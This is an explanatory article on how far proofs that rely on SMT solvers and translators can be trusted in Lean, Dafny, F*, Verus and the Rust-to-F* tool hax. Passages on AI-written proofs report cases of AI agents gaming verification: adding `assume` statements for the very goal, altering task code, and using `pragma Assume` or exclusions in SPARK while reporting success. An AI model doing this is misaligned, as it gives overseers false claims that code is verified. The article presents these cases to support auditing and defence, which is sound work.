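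The checker then has to be trusted instead. According to Philipp, Carcara has no correctness proof and skips some steps, while other approaches cover only part of a solver's rules, theories or preprocessing. Even checkers for SAT certificates, where the logic is far simpler, have accepted false proofs. One of them, drat-trim, treated a number with a leading zero as octal, so it read −010 as −8. Philipp gave it a formula requiring x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, with the second requirement written as −010. These requirements do not conflict, but drat-trim read the second as requiring x₈ to be false and accepted a one-line proof of a contradiction.

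The checker must also confirm that the certificate belongs to the file. An SMT-LIB file can add assertions temporarily, between the commands `push` and `pop`:

```
(declare-const x Int)
(assert (> x 0))
(push 1)
(assert (< x 0))
(pop 1)
(check-sat)
```

Only x > 0 remains when the solver reaches `check-sat`, so the correct answer is "satisfiable". Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver that produces certificates, ignored `push` and `pop`, so it would combine x > 0 with x < 0, answer "unsatisfiable" and write a valid proof that the two conflict. Philipp's own SAT checker, which has a correctness proof, accepted a certificate of this kind because the proof was correct for the formulas it contained.

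Philipp's SMT checkers avoid this problem by reading the input file themselves. They certify a result only if every step on which the final contradiction depends passes. An assumption passes only if it is an assertion that is active at that point in the file, and a hole always fails.

This confirms that the certificate belongs to the file, but not yet that the file correctly translates the theorem. Neither Ethos nor Carcara takes the Lean statement as input, so either could correctly accept a refutation of a file that contains the wrong subtraction rule. Better certificates or a formally verified checker would not prevent this.

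### What AI provers deliver

When an AI prover uses a solver, the finished proof may not depend on it. LeanHammer, for example, searches for a proof with external help and then, according to Reservoir's *LeanHammer*, suggests a tactic script that can replace the call to the hammer. A recipient of that script needs neither the solver nor the translator. A script that calls Lean-SMT needs cvc5 to run each time someone rebuilds the file, but the recipient does not have to trust cvc5 because the resulting proof term contains only steps for the kernel to check.

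Many AI-written Lean proofs can avoid external solvers by using `grind`. It works directly on Lean's expressions, without translating them to first-order logic, and produces a proof term for the kernel. Lean (2026) presents better tactics of this kind as a way to make AI provers stronger, since one command can replace many small steps.

In program verification, solver answers are more likely to remain in the result. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) gives an example from Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean. To show that a short program correctly detects non-prime numbers, Velvet generates 15 verification conditions. SMT solvers, called through Lean-auto, and Lean tactics such as `grind` together settle 14 of them. The user can prove the last one by hand or pass it to an AI prover such as Aristotle.

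Velvet has a Lean proof that the 15 conditions together imply the program's correctness. But Lean-auto does not rebuild SMT proofs, so any condition settled by an SMT solver through Lean-auto depends on the solver's answer being correct. Lean's kernel would fully check the AI prover's work on the hardest condition, while some of the easier conditions could depend on an axiom.

Other projects accept either kind of evidence. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes mathematical functions that would show a physical system to be stable or safe if they meet certain conditions. These conditions count as proved if an SMT solver finds no counterexample or if Lean's kernel accepts a proof. Accepting the solver's answer requires trusting the solver and the encoding of the conditions.

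Philipp describes work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library, in which AI agents write Lean proofs about Rust code. Some of these proofs use native evaluation and `bv_decide`, so part of the result depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

*Whiel* (2026), a program verifier that combines AI with symbolic provers, takes the strictest approach of these projects. Vampire proves the verification conditions, and another tool rebuilds the proofs in Lean. Whiel then combines them with Lean theorems about its programming language to obtain a proof about the whole program. It rejects any result that uses an axiom beyond Lean's standard ones, and it certifies no result if the reconstruction fails. The user must still trust Lean's kernel and the Lean definitions of what each program command does, but not Vampire, the translation or the AI component.

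## What if the translation is the only check, as in Dafny, F* and Verus?

Dafny, F* and Verus are program verifiers, which check whether code meets a written specification. Dafny and F* are programming languages with a built-in verifier, and Verus checks programs written in Rust. All three translate the question into formulas for an SMT solver, usually Z3, and accept the answer "unsatisfiable" as confirmation that the code meets its specification. Users who distrust that answer normally can't ask for a proof that a kernel checks, as Lean users can.

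### From a function to a solver query

A specification consists of preconditions, which the caller must ensure, and postconditions, which the function must then deliver. Suppose a function returns x + 1, with the precondition x ≥ 0 and the postcondition that the result is positive. The verifier combines the code and the specification into a verification condition:

for every integer x, if x ≥ 0, then x + 1 > 0

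It then encodes the condition in SMT-LIB, negates it and calls Z3. Z3 cannot prove every true condition, as Verus' *SMT solving and automation* explains, so programmers give it hints such as lemmas, intermediate assertions and loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop).

The F* manual follows a short function through these steps. Here it is with slightly different names:

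```
let same x = x
let f (x:int) =
  if x < 0 then assert (- (same x) >= 0)
  else assert (same x >= 0)
```

The function `same` returns its argument. F* has to prove both assertions in `f`, so the condition is that −same(x) ≥ 0 whenever x < 0, and same(x) ≥ 0 otherwise. In outline, F* sends Z3 this file:

```
(declare-sort Term 0)
(declare-fun same (Term) Term)
(assert (forall ((x Term)) (= (same x) x)))
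(assert (not (forall ((x Term)) (and
  (=> (lt x zero) (geq (minus (same x)) zero))
  (=> (not (lt x zero)) (geq (same x) zero))))))
(check-sat)
```

The word `assert` marks something to prove in F*, but adds an assumption in SMT-LIB. The file's assumptions are the definition of `same` and the negated condition. Z3 can replace same(x) with x and look for an x that breaks the condition. If x is negative, then −x ≥ 0, and otherwise x ≥ 0, so there is no such x. Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", and F* accepts the function.

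The outline leaves out the axioms that connect `lt`, `geq` and `minus` to Z3's integers. F* needs them because it puts nearly all values into one sort, `Term`. One function turns a Z3 integer into a term, and another turns it back. To add two terms, the encoding converts both to integers, adds them and converts the sum back. A predicate `HasType` records the F* type of each term, much like the predicate T in CoqHammer. The real file has about 150,000 lines even for a tiny program, because F* always includes its basic library modules.

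Z3 could expand the definition of a recursive function forever, so F* gives each query a limited amount of "fuel", which caps the number of expansions. With fuel 1, Z3 cannot prove that the factorial of 1 is 1, because it would have to expand the definition twice. Too little fuel can stop Z3 from proving a true statement, but it doesn't let Z3 prove a false one. Beothy-Elo's *Effective Quantifier-Based Reasoning for Quantitative Deductive Verification* defines several encodings of this kind and proves them sound.

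The definition of a recursive function also needs a type guard. Take this artificial example:

```
let rec g (n:nat) : int = if n < 0 then g n + 1 else 0
```

The function always returns 0, because a natural number is never negative. If the encoding left out the condition that n is a natural number, Z3 could apply the definition to −1 and derive the contradiction g(−1) = g(−1) + 1, from which it could prove any assertion in the program. F* does include the condition, but if it didn't, no kernel would catch the error. According to F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver*, F* trusts both its encoding and Z3, and never builds a term that represents the proof.

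### Faults in the layers

A verified program behaves as specified only if the verifier is sound, Z3's answer is correct, and the compiler preserves the program's meaning. To be sound, the verifier must model the programming language accurately and use background axioms, about memory or sequences for example, that don't contradict each other. It must also generate a condition for everything that could go wrong and encode each condition faithfully. Cohen (2025) notes that the toolchains of such verifiers run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and that a bug in any part can make them unsound.

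In March 2024, Dafny's developers fixed a fault in how the tool generates conditions. The release notes for version 4.6.0, in Softpedia's *Dafny Changelog* (2024), mark it as a soundness issue. The fault affected two-state predicates, which compare the program's memory at two moments. Objects passed to such a predicate must already exist at the earlier moment unless the programmer declares them as new, and Dafny had not checked this.

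Background axioms are risky because one contradiction among them makes every program verify. Dafny's *RELEASE NOTES* describe a safeguard in which developers write an ordinary Dafny program that defines, say, sequences and proves their properties, which Dafny then extracts as axioms. However, the extraction probably guarantees nothing if the program defines sequences and maps in terms of each other.

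A user's definitions can have the same effect as a bad axiom. If a verifier accepted f(x) = f(x) + 1 as the definition of a mathematical function, the solver could derive 0 = 1. Jochen (2017), in *\false provable from recursive logic definition*, reported a fault with recursive definitions in Frama-C, a verifier for C programs. Its developers fixed this in version 20.

Sometimes nobody can tell which layer failed. Frama-C's *Using Z3 when predicate with access to struct defined leads to inconsistency* describes a function g that takes a pointer to a structure with one integer field, n. The precondition requires the pointer to be valid and n to be 0. The function does nothing, and its postcondition is "false", which can hold only if the function never returns. Although g returns at once, Frama-C reported all nine goals as proved, two of them by Z3.

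A second function in the file sets n to 0 and calls g, so the precondition can hold and did not cause the false proof. Frama-C "proved" the postcondition "false" for that function too. The false proofs depended on the definition of a mathematical function that reads the field n, although nothing in the file used that definition.

The person who reported the case suspected that Z3 was wrong, because the solvers Alt-Ergo and CVC4 could not prove the same goals. But the same results would occur if Frama-C's axioms contradicted each other and only Z3 found the contradiction. A checked certificate could have settled the question, since a valid refutation would have shown that the error was in the formulas.

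### Translating Rust into F*

A team can also write its program in an ordinary language and translate it into a verifier's language, which adds another translation step. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues present *hax*, a tool that does this for Rust. Cryspen, the company that develops hax, has used it with F* to verify much of its code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum computers. F* checks the translated program, so the result applies to the Rust program only if hax preserves its meaning.

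Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, examined the 35 phases of this translation and found three classes of gap: translation infidelity, unverifiable trust boundaries and specification gaming. The paper demonstrates them with five small cryptographic programs. Each program compiles, passes its functional tests and goes through hax without a warning, yet has a security gap. F* fully verified three of the five, according to *The Verification Facade*, an account of the study by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software.

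Translation infidelity means that the F* program behaves differently from the Rust program. For example, when a sum in Rust is too large for its type, a debug build stops the program, but a release build silently wraps around, so 255 + 1 gives 0 for 8-bit numbers. hax follows the debug behaviour, but users run release builds. Kobeissi's example is an ML-KEM arithmetic routine in a file that F* verified. The routine works for inputs within a stated range. For an input outside that range, the F* version stops, while the released program can return a wrong number. This matters mainly when unverified code calls the routine, because a verified caller would have to prove that its input is in range.

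Loops give weaker evidence for this class. F* proves that a `while` loop terminates by checking that a number gets smaller on each round. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax supplies the constant 0, and F* then has to prove 0 < 0. Two of Kobeissi's programs contain such loops, including the ML-DSA signing loop that discards candidate signatures that would leak the secret key. Symbolic Software argues that F* cannot prove anything about what these loops do, so it could not distinguish a correct loop from a broken one.

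An impossible condition should make verification fail, however, and F* did reject both files, though Symbolic Software attributes the rejections to an unrelated limitation of F*. A tutorial on the same web page as Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) shows the same default when hax translates to Lean, and Lean reports errors until the user supplies a better number. The problem with the loops is therefore likely to go unnoticed mainly when a project skips the proofs for the module that contains them. Symbolic Software reports that projects using hax do this in practice.

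When hax's F* library declares an operation without defining it, F* cannot verify what the operation computes, so that part must be taken on trust. The declaration for rotating the bits of a word, for example, specifies only that the result is a 32-bit word. The cipher ChaCha20 rotates words by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places, but F* would also accept Kobeissi's file with 15, 11, 7 and 6. The missing definition stops F* from proving that the rotations are right, but it cannot make a false statement provable. Standard test vectors would expose the wrong numbers.

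Specification gaming is the most serious class for anyone who receives code from an AI system. hax lets programmers write `assume!(P)`, which does nothing when the Rust program runs but becomes an axiom in F*. Kobeissi's program prepares a secret key for Ed25519 signatures. It should clear the top bit of the last byte, but it sets the bit instead and then assumes that the bit is clear. A byte of 5, for example, becomes 133, and the assumption is false. F* now has contradictory facts, so it can prove every later claim in the function. The signatures still pass the usual test of signing a message and verifying it.

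Symbolic Software also says that hax provides real verification for code that fits hax's model, such as arithmetic with explicit bounds and loops with a fixed range. In its experiments, F* rejected functions that violated their postconditions.

Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had accepted part of the criticism before the study appeared. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, February 2026) lists the hax toolchain, F* and the Rust compiler among the things that need careful review and testing. Cryspen's monthly updates on hax from April to August do not mention Kobeissi's study. hax 0.4 has since moved its Lean translation to another system, Aeneas, but its F* translation still uses the older engine.

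Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. Symbolic Software, which was in an open dispute with Cryspen, answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). One of its three examples is a lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers. These range from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma states that each fits in a single bit. The project's documentation listed the module as verified, but the default build settings accepted the proofs of slow modules without running them.

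The other two examples are errors in the ML-KEM specification. One is a wrong rounding constant that can make decompressing 0 give 832 instead of 0. The Rust code is correct and so disagrees with the specification, but the project had not checked the proof that should connect them. These cases show that a recipient has to run the verifier with every proof switched on before trusting a claim that code is verified. They do not show a fault in hax's translation or in Z3.

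### Proofs written by AI systems

AI agents now write such proofs at a scale few human teams could match. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) describes how agents wrote over 100,000 lines of F* and its extension Pulse for about 50 textbook algorithms. Swamy gave instructions in English and wrote none of the code or proofs. That left about 5,000 lines of specification for people to review. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports two further projects of over 100,000 lines each: a memory manager for the OCaml language and an implementation of the internet security protocol TLS 1.3.

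Benchmarks give more controlled evidence. DafnyBench removes the hints from Dafny programs, and a model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept each program. The best result rose from about 68% in the original study to 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on writing verified programs from formal specifications. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) draws 849 proof tasks from eight real Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator.

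| Benchmark | Task | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Restore hints in 782 Dafny programs | 89% |
| Vericoding, Verina tasks | Write verified Dafny programs | 76% |
| Vericoding, Verina tasks | Write verified Verus programs | 31% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Write 849 Verus proofs | 94% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, no lemmas | Write 460 of these proofs without the human lemmas | 87% |

The best results all come from 2025 models, so current systems probably do better. On VeruSAGE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. Without the human lemmas, it proved only 41% of the tasks from the hardest project, at $96 each. Models also finished 33 operating-system proofs that human experts had not yet completed.

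These scores mean little if a model can change the task. *DafnyPro* (2026) gives an example in which a model changed the starting value of a variable while adding hints to a program. Simple text comparisons can miss such changes, so DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to remove the new hints and checks that the remaining program is identical to the original. Yang and colleagues gave their agents a similar checker that prevents them from modifying the task.

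Another way to cheat is to assume the result. In a Verus example from *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a function should return "true" exactly when every number in a list is below a threshold. At the end of the code, the model added an `assume` statement that every number is below the threshold, which is what it had to prove. The evaluators compare the original program with the model's version and look for new uses of `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and similar keywords. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits* describes a stricter F* option that turns any such assumption into an error.

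A keyword list has to cover every way to bypass verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent writing cryptographic software in SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada whose verifier also relies on SMT solvers. When the agent could not prove some conditions, it used `pragma Assume` to make the verifier accept them without proof, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. Philipp could not ban exclusions completely, because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside the verifier.

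F* has a less obvious way to bypass the check. One of its options adds a line chosen by the user to the solver's file, and the manual warns that the line `(assert false)` makes every query pass. A search for assumptions in the F* code would miss this line unless the search also covered the options.

Lean's list of axioms makes this part of the audit easier. The Lean benchmark *Vero* (2026) copies only the parts that an agent may edit into a fresh version of the task and rejects any axiom outside a permitted list. Even so, it also uses a rule-based detector and a language model to look for subtler tricks, such as definitions that behave differently in proofs and in compiled code.

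None of these checks tests the verifier itself. On tasks without human lemmas, Opus 4.5 ran Verus more than 16 times per task on average, changing its proof until Verus accepted it. If Verus had accepted an attempt only because of a fault in the encoding, the benchmark would still have counted a success, because the program and specification would have been unchanged and the file would have contained no forbidden keyword.

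### Automation against a smaller trusted base

The main advantage of these verifiers is how much they prove without help. Yang and colleagues show a Verus proof by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which 16 lines were unnecessary because the solver could derive the result from one library lemma. Philipp's agents produced SPARK code with 49,280 verified conditions. For one encryption scheme, a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work, while supervising the agent took roughly six hours. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, but from a single comparison.

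The tools also have a track record in widely used software. Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*, a cryptographic library verified in F*. Bhargavan, who worked on it, reports that in nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C code around the library. This is good evidence that unsound proofs have not caused many failures in HACL*. It is weaker evidence about proofs by AI agents, because they search for anything the verifier will accept.

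Testing can find faults in the verifiers too. Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) describe a method for testing Dafny with random programs, some of which violate their specifications. If Dafny accepts one of these, it has a soundness bug. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, but its author is not fully convinced that bugs in such tools are dangerous in practice.

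A verified program can also be tested directly. Philipp's agent swapped two fields in a formula for deriving encryption keys, and every condition still passed because no specification covered the formula. The error was discovered when the program failed to communicate with OpenSSH, a standard implementation of the same protocol. Testing could also expose a wrong encoding that let a broken program pass, but most mathematical theorems have no comparable test.

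Kernel-checked proofs leave fewer layers to trust. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translate Rust cryptographic code into Lean, where AI provers write the proofs and Lean's kernel checks them. This approach doesn't rely on an SMT encoding, but it still relies on the translation from Rust to Lean, which could have gaps like those Kobeissi found in hax.

Teams can combine the two approaches. In Philipp's project, SMT solvers failed on two kinds of condition, one about byte positions and one about rearranging bits. The agent proved these in Isabelle, whose kernel checked each step, and Philipp relied on the solvers for nearly everything else. Teams can also keep the solver and verify the translation. Aguirre, Hriţcu and colleagues began this work for F\* in *Towards a Provably Correct Encoding from F\* to SMT*, but the F\* manual still describes it as work in progress.

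Someone who receives a Dafny, F* or Verus proof can rerun the verifier, but this repeats the same translation and search. The result may also change with the solver's version. Beothy-Elo gives an example from Caesar, a verifier for programs that make random choices. After an update from Z3 4.12.1 to 4.12.5, a program that had verified in under a second timed out after five minutes. Rechecking a finished proof term in a kernel avoids this problem because it involves no search.

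## How can a translation be shown to preserve meaning?

Anyone who accepts a solver's answer without reconstruction needs another reason to believe that the translation is faithful. Developers can prove once that the translator is faithful for every problem, or they can make it produce a proof on each run that this particular output is faithful. A one-off theorem adds nothing to the running time, but it must describe the translator exactly, and developers have to repair it whenever the translator changes. Per-run proofs take extra time, but they work even when the translator is too large to verify.

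### crush's soundness theorem

He and colleagues proved a one-off theorem, checked in Lean, about how crush encodes functions. Let T be a finite set of higher-order formulas, and let D(T) be the first-order formulas that the encoding produces from T. The theorem is that if D(T) is unsatisfiable, then so is T.

The higher-order language has truth values, basic types such as A, and function types such as A → A. Its formulas can define functions, apply them and quantify over them. The first-order language keeps the truth values and basic types but replaces each function type with a sort Fn and applies functions with `app`.

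A false claim shows how the proof works. Let h be a function from A to A, and suppose someone claims that applying h twice is the same as applying it once:

(x ↦ h(h(x))) = h

This fails if A contains just 0 and 1 and h swaps them, because swapping twice changes nothing. The encoding names the left side c and the right side d, and produces these formulas:

∀x. app(c, x) = h(h(x))

∀x. app(d, x) = h(x)

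∀f, g. (∀x. app(f, x) = app(g, x)) → f = g

c ≠ d

The opening two formulas define c and d. Then come the axiom that functions with equal outputs are equal, and the negated claim.

He and colleagues show how to convert any counterexample to the original problem into a counterexample to its translation. They start from an interpretation M of the higher-order formulas and build an interpretation M* of the first-order ones. M* interprets the basic types as M does. Its sort Fn contains all the functions of the original function type, `app` applies a function to its argument, and each new symbol stands for the function it replaced. In the example, Fn has four elements, because there are four functions from {0, 1} to itself. With c as the identity function and d as the function that swaps 0 and 1, all four formulas are true.

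The general proof needs two lemmas. One states that every translated expression has the same value in M* as the original has in M. He and colleagues prove it by induction on the structure of the expression. If f and a keep their values, then so does f(a), because `app` is ordinary function application in M*. Quantifiers keep their meaning because Fn contains exactly the functions that the original quantifier ranged over. If a function's definition mentions outside variables, as the earlier NAND function's would if its mask could vary, its symbol takes those variables as arguments. These arguments are enough to determine the function because it depends on nothing else.

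The other lemma is that every axiom the encoding adds is true in M*. Without it, an extra axiom could rule out the counterexample. For example, if crush wrongly defined app(d, x) as h(h(x)), c and d would always give the same output. They would then be equal, so the solver could prove the false claim.

The theorem follows by contradiction. Suppose D(T) is unsatisfiable but some interpretation M satisfies T. The translated formulas keep their values in M*, so they are true there, and the added axioms are also true in M*. M* therefore satisfies D(T), which contradicts the assumption.

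### What the theorem leaves out

Before crush encodes functions, it unfolds definitions, copies general lemmas for particular types and substitutes particular values into them. It builds a Lean proof for each result as it goes, so this preprocessing is guaranteed separately for each run rather than by the theorem. For instance, crush obtains a copy of a lemma for integers by applying the lemma's Lean proof to the type of integers.

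Two connections have no proof of either kind. Nobody has proved that crush correctly represents a Lean expression as a formula of the higher-order language, or that the SMT-LIB file matches the first-order formulas. For example, if a bug gave two different functions h and k the same name in the file, the solver could prove that h(x) = k(x) for every x.

The formal model also treats addition, subtraction and bit-vector operations as arbitrary functions, so a translator could have the wrong rule for natural-number subtraction without violating the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover encodings written by users either. The model assumes that every basic type has at least one element, so the theorem cannot rule out the earlier error about empty types.

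Most of the errors described earlier thus lie outside the theorem. He and his colleagues plan to extend it to cover the step from Lean to SMT-LIB.

### Lean-auto's embedding and its checker

Qian and colleagues justify Lean-auto's translation with proofs instead of interpretations. They define an embedding of higher-order logic into dependent type theory that sends each higher-order formula to a proposition Lean could express. They then prove that replacing Lean-auto's plain names with the original expressions keeps types correct, so the replacement also keeps a proof valid.

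Lean and Rocq arrange types in levels called universes, but ordinary higher-order logic has only one level, so a translation must handle the levels separately. Lean-auto moves all values to a common level, using pairs of functions that undo each other. Qian and colleagues prove that forgetting the levels is harmless at this stage. CoqHammer drops Rocq's universe rules, which is riskier because its formulas can still quantify over types, whereas monomorphization has already removed such quantifiers from Lean-auto's formulas.

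These arguments concern the method on paper, and the program that implements it could still contain a bug. When Lean-auto works with Duper, it guards against this by using a verified checker (a program proved correct) to help turn Duper's result into a Lean proof, which the kernel then checks. Lean-auto does not do this for results from Z3, cvc5 and Zipperposition.

Qian and colleagues suggest that Lean-auto may be slow partly because of the checker and partly because it often tests whether two expressions are equal by computation. The checker is probably not the main reason, because in the Mathlib test Lean-auto was also much slower than Aesop when it used the three provers that don't involve the checker. This comparison is rough because the average times cover different sets of theorems.

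### Verified generators of verification conditions

Program verifiers also translate programs into formulas, and developers can prove a theorem about that translation. Suppose the command `x := x + 1` must leave x positive. The verifier replaces x with x + 1 in the postcondition x > 0 and obtains x + 1 > 0, which must follow from the precondition. It handles a sequence of commands by working backwards from the last one, and an if-statement by producing a condition for each branch.

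A soundness theorem for the generator states that if the condition is true, the program meets its specification. Developers can prove it by induction on the structure of the program. The proof would expose a generator that forgot the `else` branch. Take this program, which should end with x ≥ 0:

```
if x < 0 then x := 0 else x := -1
```

The `then` branch meets the specification, but the `else` branch does not. The faulty generator would produce a true condition for this incorrect program, so the induction would fail at if-statements.

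The Lean proof behind Velvet's conditions is of this kind. Velvet generates the conditions with Loom, a framework for building verifiers. Loom also produced 734 of the 754 conditions in crush's test. Such a proof requires a formal definition of what programs do. It covers only the steps up to the verification condition, so the translation from there to the solver needs its own justification.

Some encodings were in use long before anyone proved them sound. Dafny introduced the "fuel" limit on recursive functions and F* adopted it, but Beothy-Elo found no formal treatment of it before writing the soundness proofs mentioned earlier. Those proofs cover the encodings as mathematical definitions, so they would not reveal a programming error in Dafny or F*.

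### A new proof for every run

Dafny and another verifier, Viper, translate programs into Boogie, a simple language designed for verification. Boogie's verifier then generates the condition and calls the solver. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues, 2024) considers it infeasible to prove such a translator correct once for all programs. The Dafny-to-Boogie translator has about 17,200 lines of C# and the Viper-to-Boogie translator about 8,500 lines of Scala, and neither C# nor Scala has a complete formal definition.

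A modified version of the Viper-to-Boogie translator writes an Isabelle proof along with each translation. The proof shows that if the Boogie program is correct, then the Viper program is correct. Anyone can check the proof in Isabelle without trusting the translator.

The proof has to connect two different languages. Viper programs store objects in a shared memory, called the heap, and need permission to use each location. A permission is a number between 0 and 1. Reading a location requires a permission above 0, and writing to it requires a permission of 1. Boogie has only variables, so the translator represents the heap and the permissions as variables and inserts explicit checks.

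A Viper program fails if it writes to a location while holding a permission of only one half. If the translator omits the check for this, the Boogie program could be correct even though the Viper program is not. The Isabelle proof uses forward simulation, which follows both programs step by step. It must show that whenever the Viper program can fail, the Boogie program can fail too, and that otherwise both reach matching states. Without the check, the Boogie program would have no failure to match the one in Viper, so Isabelle would reject the proof.

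Some checks are in a different part of the Boogie program from the code that needs them. For speed, the translator checks that a method's specification makes sense once, instead of at each call. The proof for a call therefore has to record that it depends on the earlier check.

Parthasarathy and colleagues cover a core part of Viper that includes object fields, method calls and if-statements. They leave out loops, functions that read the heap and Viper's more complex ways of describing memory, though they expect loops to be easy to add. Isabelle accepted the generated proofs for all their test programs without human help. The team designed the method to suit other translators, such as Dafny's, but has applied it only to Viper.

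Similar proofs exist for the translation from Boogie to verification conditions. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (2021) describes a version of Boogie's verifier that produces an Isabelle certificate for each procedure. In selected test programs, the certificates were 41 to 89 times as long as the code, and Isabelle usually took less than a second per line of code to check them. At those rates, a 200-line program would need 8,200 to 17,800 lines of Isabelle and up to about three minutes of checking, which is acceptable if developers check only the versions they release.

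The Boogie certificates cover three of the most complicated steps in the verifier. *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (2021) points out that the certificates do not prove the verification condition itself. A complete proof would also need a checked solver certificate for that condition. The user must also trust Isabelle's kernel and the Isabelle definitions of Viper and Boogie. If the definition of Viper were wrong, the proof would be about a slightly different language.

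### A chain is as faithful as its weakest step

A Viper program goes through several translations before it reaches the solver, and each may have a different guarantee. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) works out how such guarantees combine. It presents hurdy-gurdy, a system that translates programs through a series of languages until a solver can answer questions about them. AI agents wrote all of the system's code and most of the paper, and no human reviewed either for semantic correctness, but Lean has checked proofs of the main rules for combining translations.

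Hurdy-gurdy can test most translations on a given program. It runs the original program in one interpreter and the translated program in another, then converts the second result back into the terms of the original language. The two results must agree on a declared list of observable values, such as the contents of the processor's registers.

Kirsch assigns each translation one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, nothing is known about the translation. At the second, it always gives the same output for the same input, though the output may be wrong. At the third, it has passed the interpreter test on the current program. At the highest, it is faithful for every program it accepts.

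A chain of translations has the lowest level of any of its steps. Suppose the translation from X to Y is faithful for every program, but the one from Y to Z has passed the test on only one program. The chain is then known to be faithful only for that program, because the first step cannot correct a mistake in the second. For C programs, hurdy-gurdy starts with a fixed version of the compiler gcc. This step is reproducible but has no interpreter test, so the whole chain is only reproducible, however good the later steps are. The evidence that meaning is preserved covers only the steps after compilation.

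The steps must also be compatible with each other. Suppose the step from A to B computes a register's final value from a field called h in the B program's result, but the step from B to C is guaranteed to preserve only another field, g. Each translation can pass its own test while the chain returns the wrong register value. Kirsch's theorem therefore requires each conversion back to use only values that the next step preserves.

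### Why counterexamples are easier to check

If a solver reports that a particular input makes a program fail, the user can run the original program on that input. If the program does fail, the report is correct, even if the translators or the solver contain errors. The user can't do this check when the solver reports that no input makes the program fail, because there is no specific input to run.

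One of Kirsch's examples is a program that squares a 64-bit number x, with arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴. The result cannot be 3, because the square of an even number is divisible by 4 and the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Wrapping around doesn't change the remainder, since 2⁶⁴ is divisible by 4.

Now suppose the translator has a bug that turns multiplication into addition, so the solver receives x + x instead of x². It still answers that 3 is impossible, because x + x is always even. The answer is right for the wrong reason. Changing the target from 3 to 6 or 9 shows the difference between the two kinds of report:

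| Target | Correct answer | Solver's answer for x + x | Running the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Impossible | Possible, with x = 3 | Gives 9, so the report is rejected |
| 9 | Possible, with x = 3 | Impossible | No input to try |

The bug only wastes some time when the target is 6, but when the target is 9 it produces a false guarantee, which could not be detected from the solver's answer.

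The example supports Kirsch's argument, but only if the interpreter is correct. hurdy-gurdy once had this bug in its translator for RISC-V, a type of processor, and its RISC-V interpreter had the same bug. For the target 6, that interpreter would have computed 3 + 3 = 6 and confirmed a false report. The interpreter test could not detect the error because the translator and interpreter shared it, and only a manual audit revealed it.

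Kirsch gathered more evidence on the original question about 3. Three solvers found it impossible, and a formally verified checker accepted a certificate, all in 0.36 seconds. The certificate does not show that the solver's formula correctly represents the program for all 2⁶⁴ inputs, and Kirsch acknowledges that passing tests on some inputs doesn't show this either.

If a solver offers x = 2 and y = 3 as a counterexample to x − y + y = x in the natural numbers, a user can confirm it in Lean by calculation. An answer of "unsatisfiable" would support an AI-written proof, but it is a claim about every interpretation, so the user can rely on it only if the translation is correct.

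### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Developers who cannot prove a translator correct can still test it. In one test, they ask the solver to prove "false" from the background axioms alone. The test must exclude the theorem's own hypotheses, because a valid theorem can have contradictory hypotheses.

The test can miss a contradiction that later produces a false proof. Suppose a faulty translator adds this axiom:

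∀x. f(x) = f(x) + 1

Solvers often use E-matching, which can apply a general statement only if the problem contains a suitable term, as He and colleagues explain. With only the axioms, there may be no term such as f(3), so the solver stops and the test misses a contradiction. A user's goal that mentions f(3) supplies the missing term, and the solver can then prove anything. Adding sample terms for each function makes the test stronger.

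Comparing two independently written translators can detect errors that leave the axioms consistent. hurdy-gurdy has two routes from RISC-V to the solver's language, one based on the written manual and the other on an official formal model. Kirsch used both to answer 78 questions about ten test programs, and both routes gave the same answer every time.

Agreement between two translators is weaker evidence if they share code or assumptions. Both routes used the same library to write their output, and a bug in it once put lines in the wrong order in every file. Z3 accepted the files anyway, and the bug was found only when other solvers were added to Kirsch's system. Two Lean translators could likewise agree on a false theorem if both turned `Fin n`, which is empty when `n` is 0, into an SMT-LIB sort, which always has an element.

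Kirsch also measured how well the tests detect shared mistakes by putting the same six errors into both the RISC-V interpreter and one of the translators. The interpreter test missed all six, comparison with the other route caught four, and a separate simulator built from the official model caught all six. On the first attempt, every test had missed one of the errors, which confused signed with unsigned comparison, because the test programs only compared numbers with the same sign.

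Another experiment put errors into the translator alone. The final tests caught all 55 altered versions, 51 with the interpreter test and four with the 78 questions. In an earlier round, the tests missed errors in shift instructions because they shifted only zeros. They also missed an error that replaced "less than" with "at most" until they compared equal numbers. Kirsch improved the tests after seeing these failures, so the final result does not show how many unfamiliar errors they would miss.

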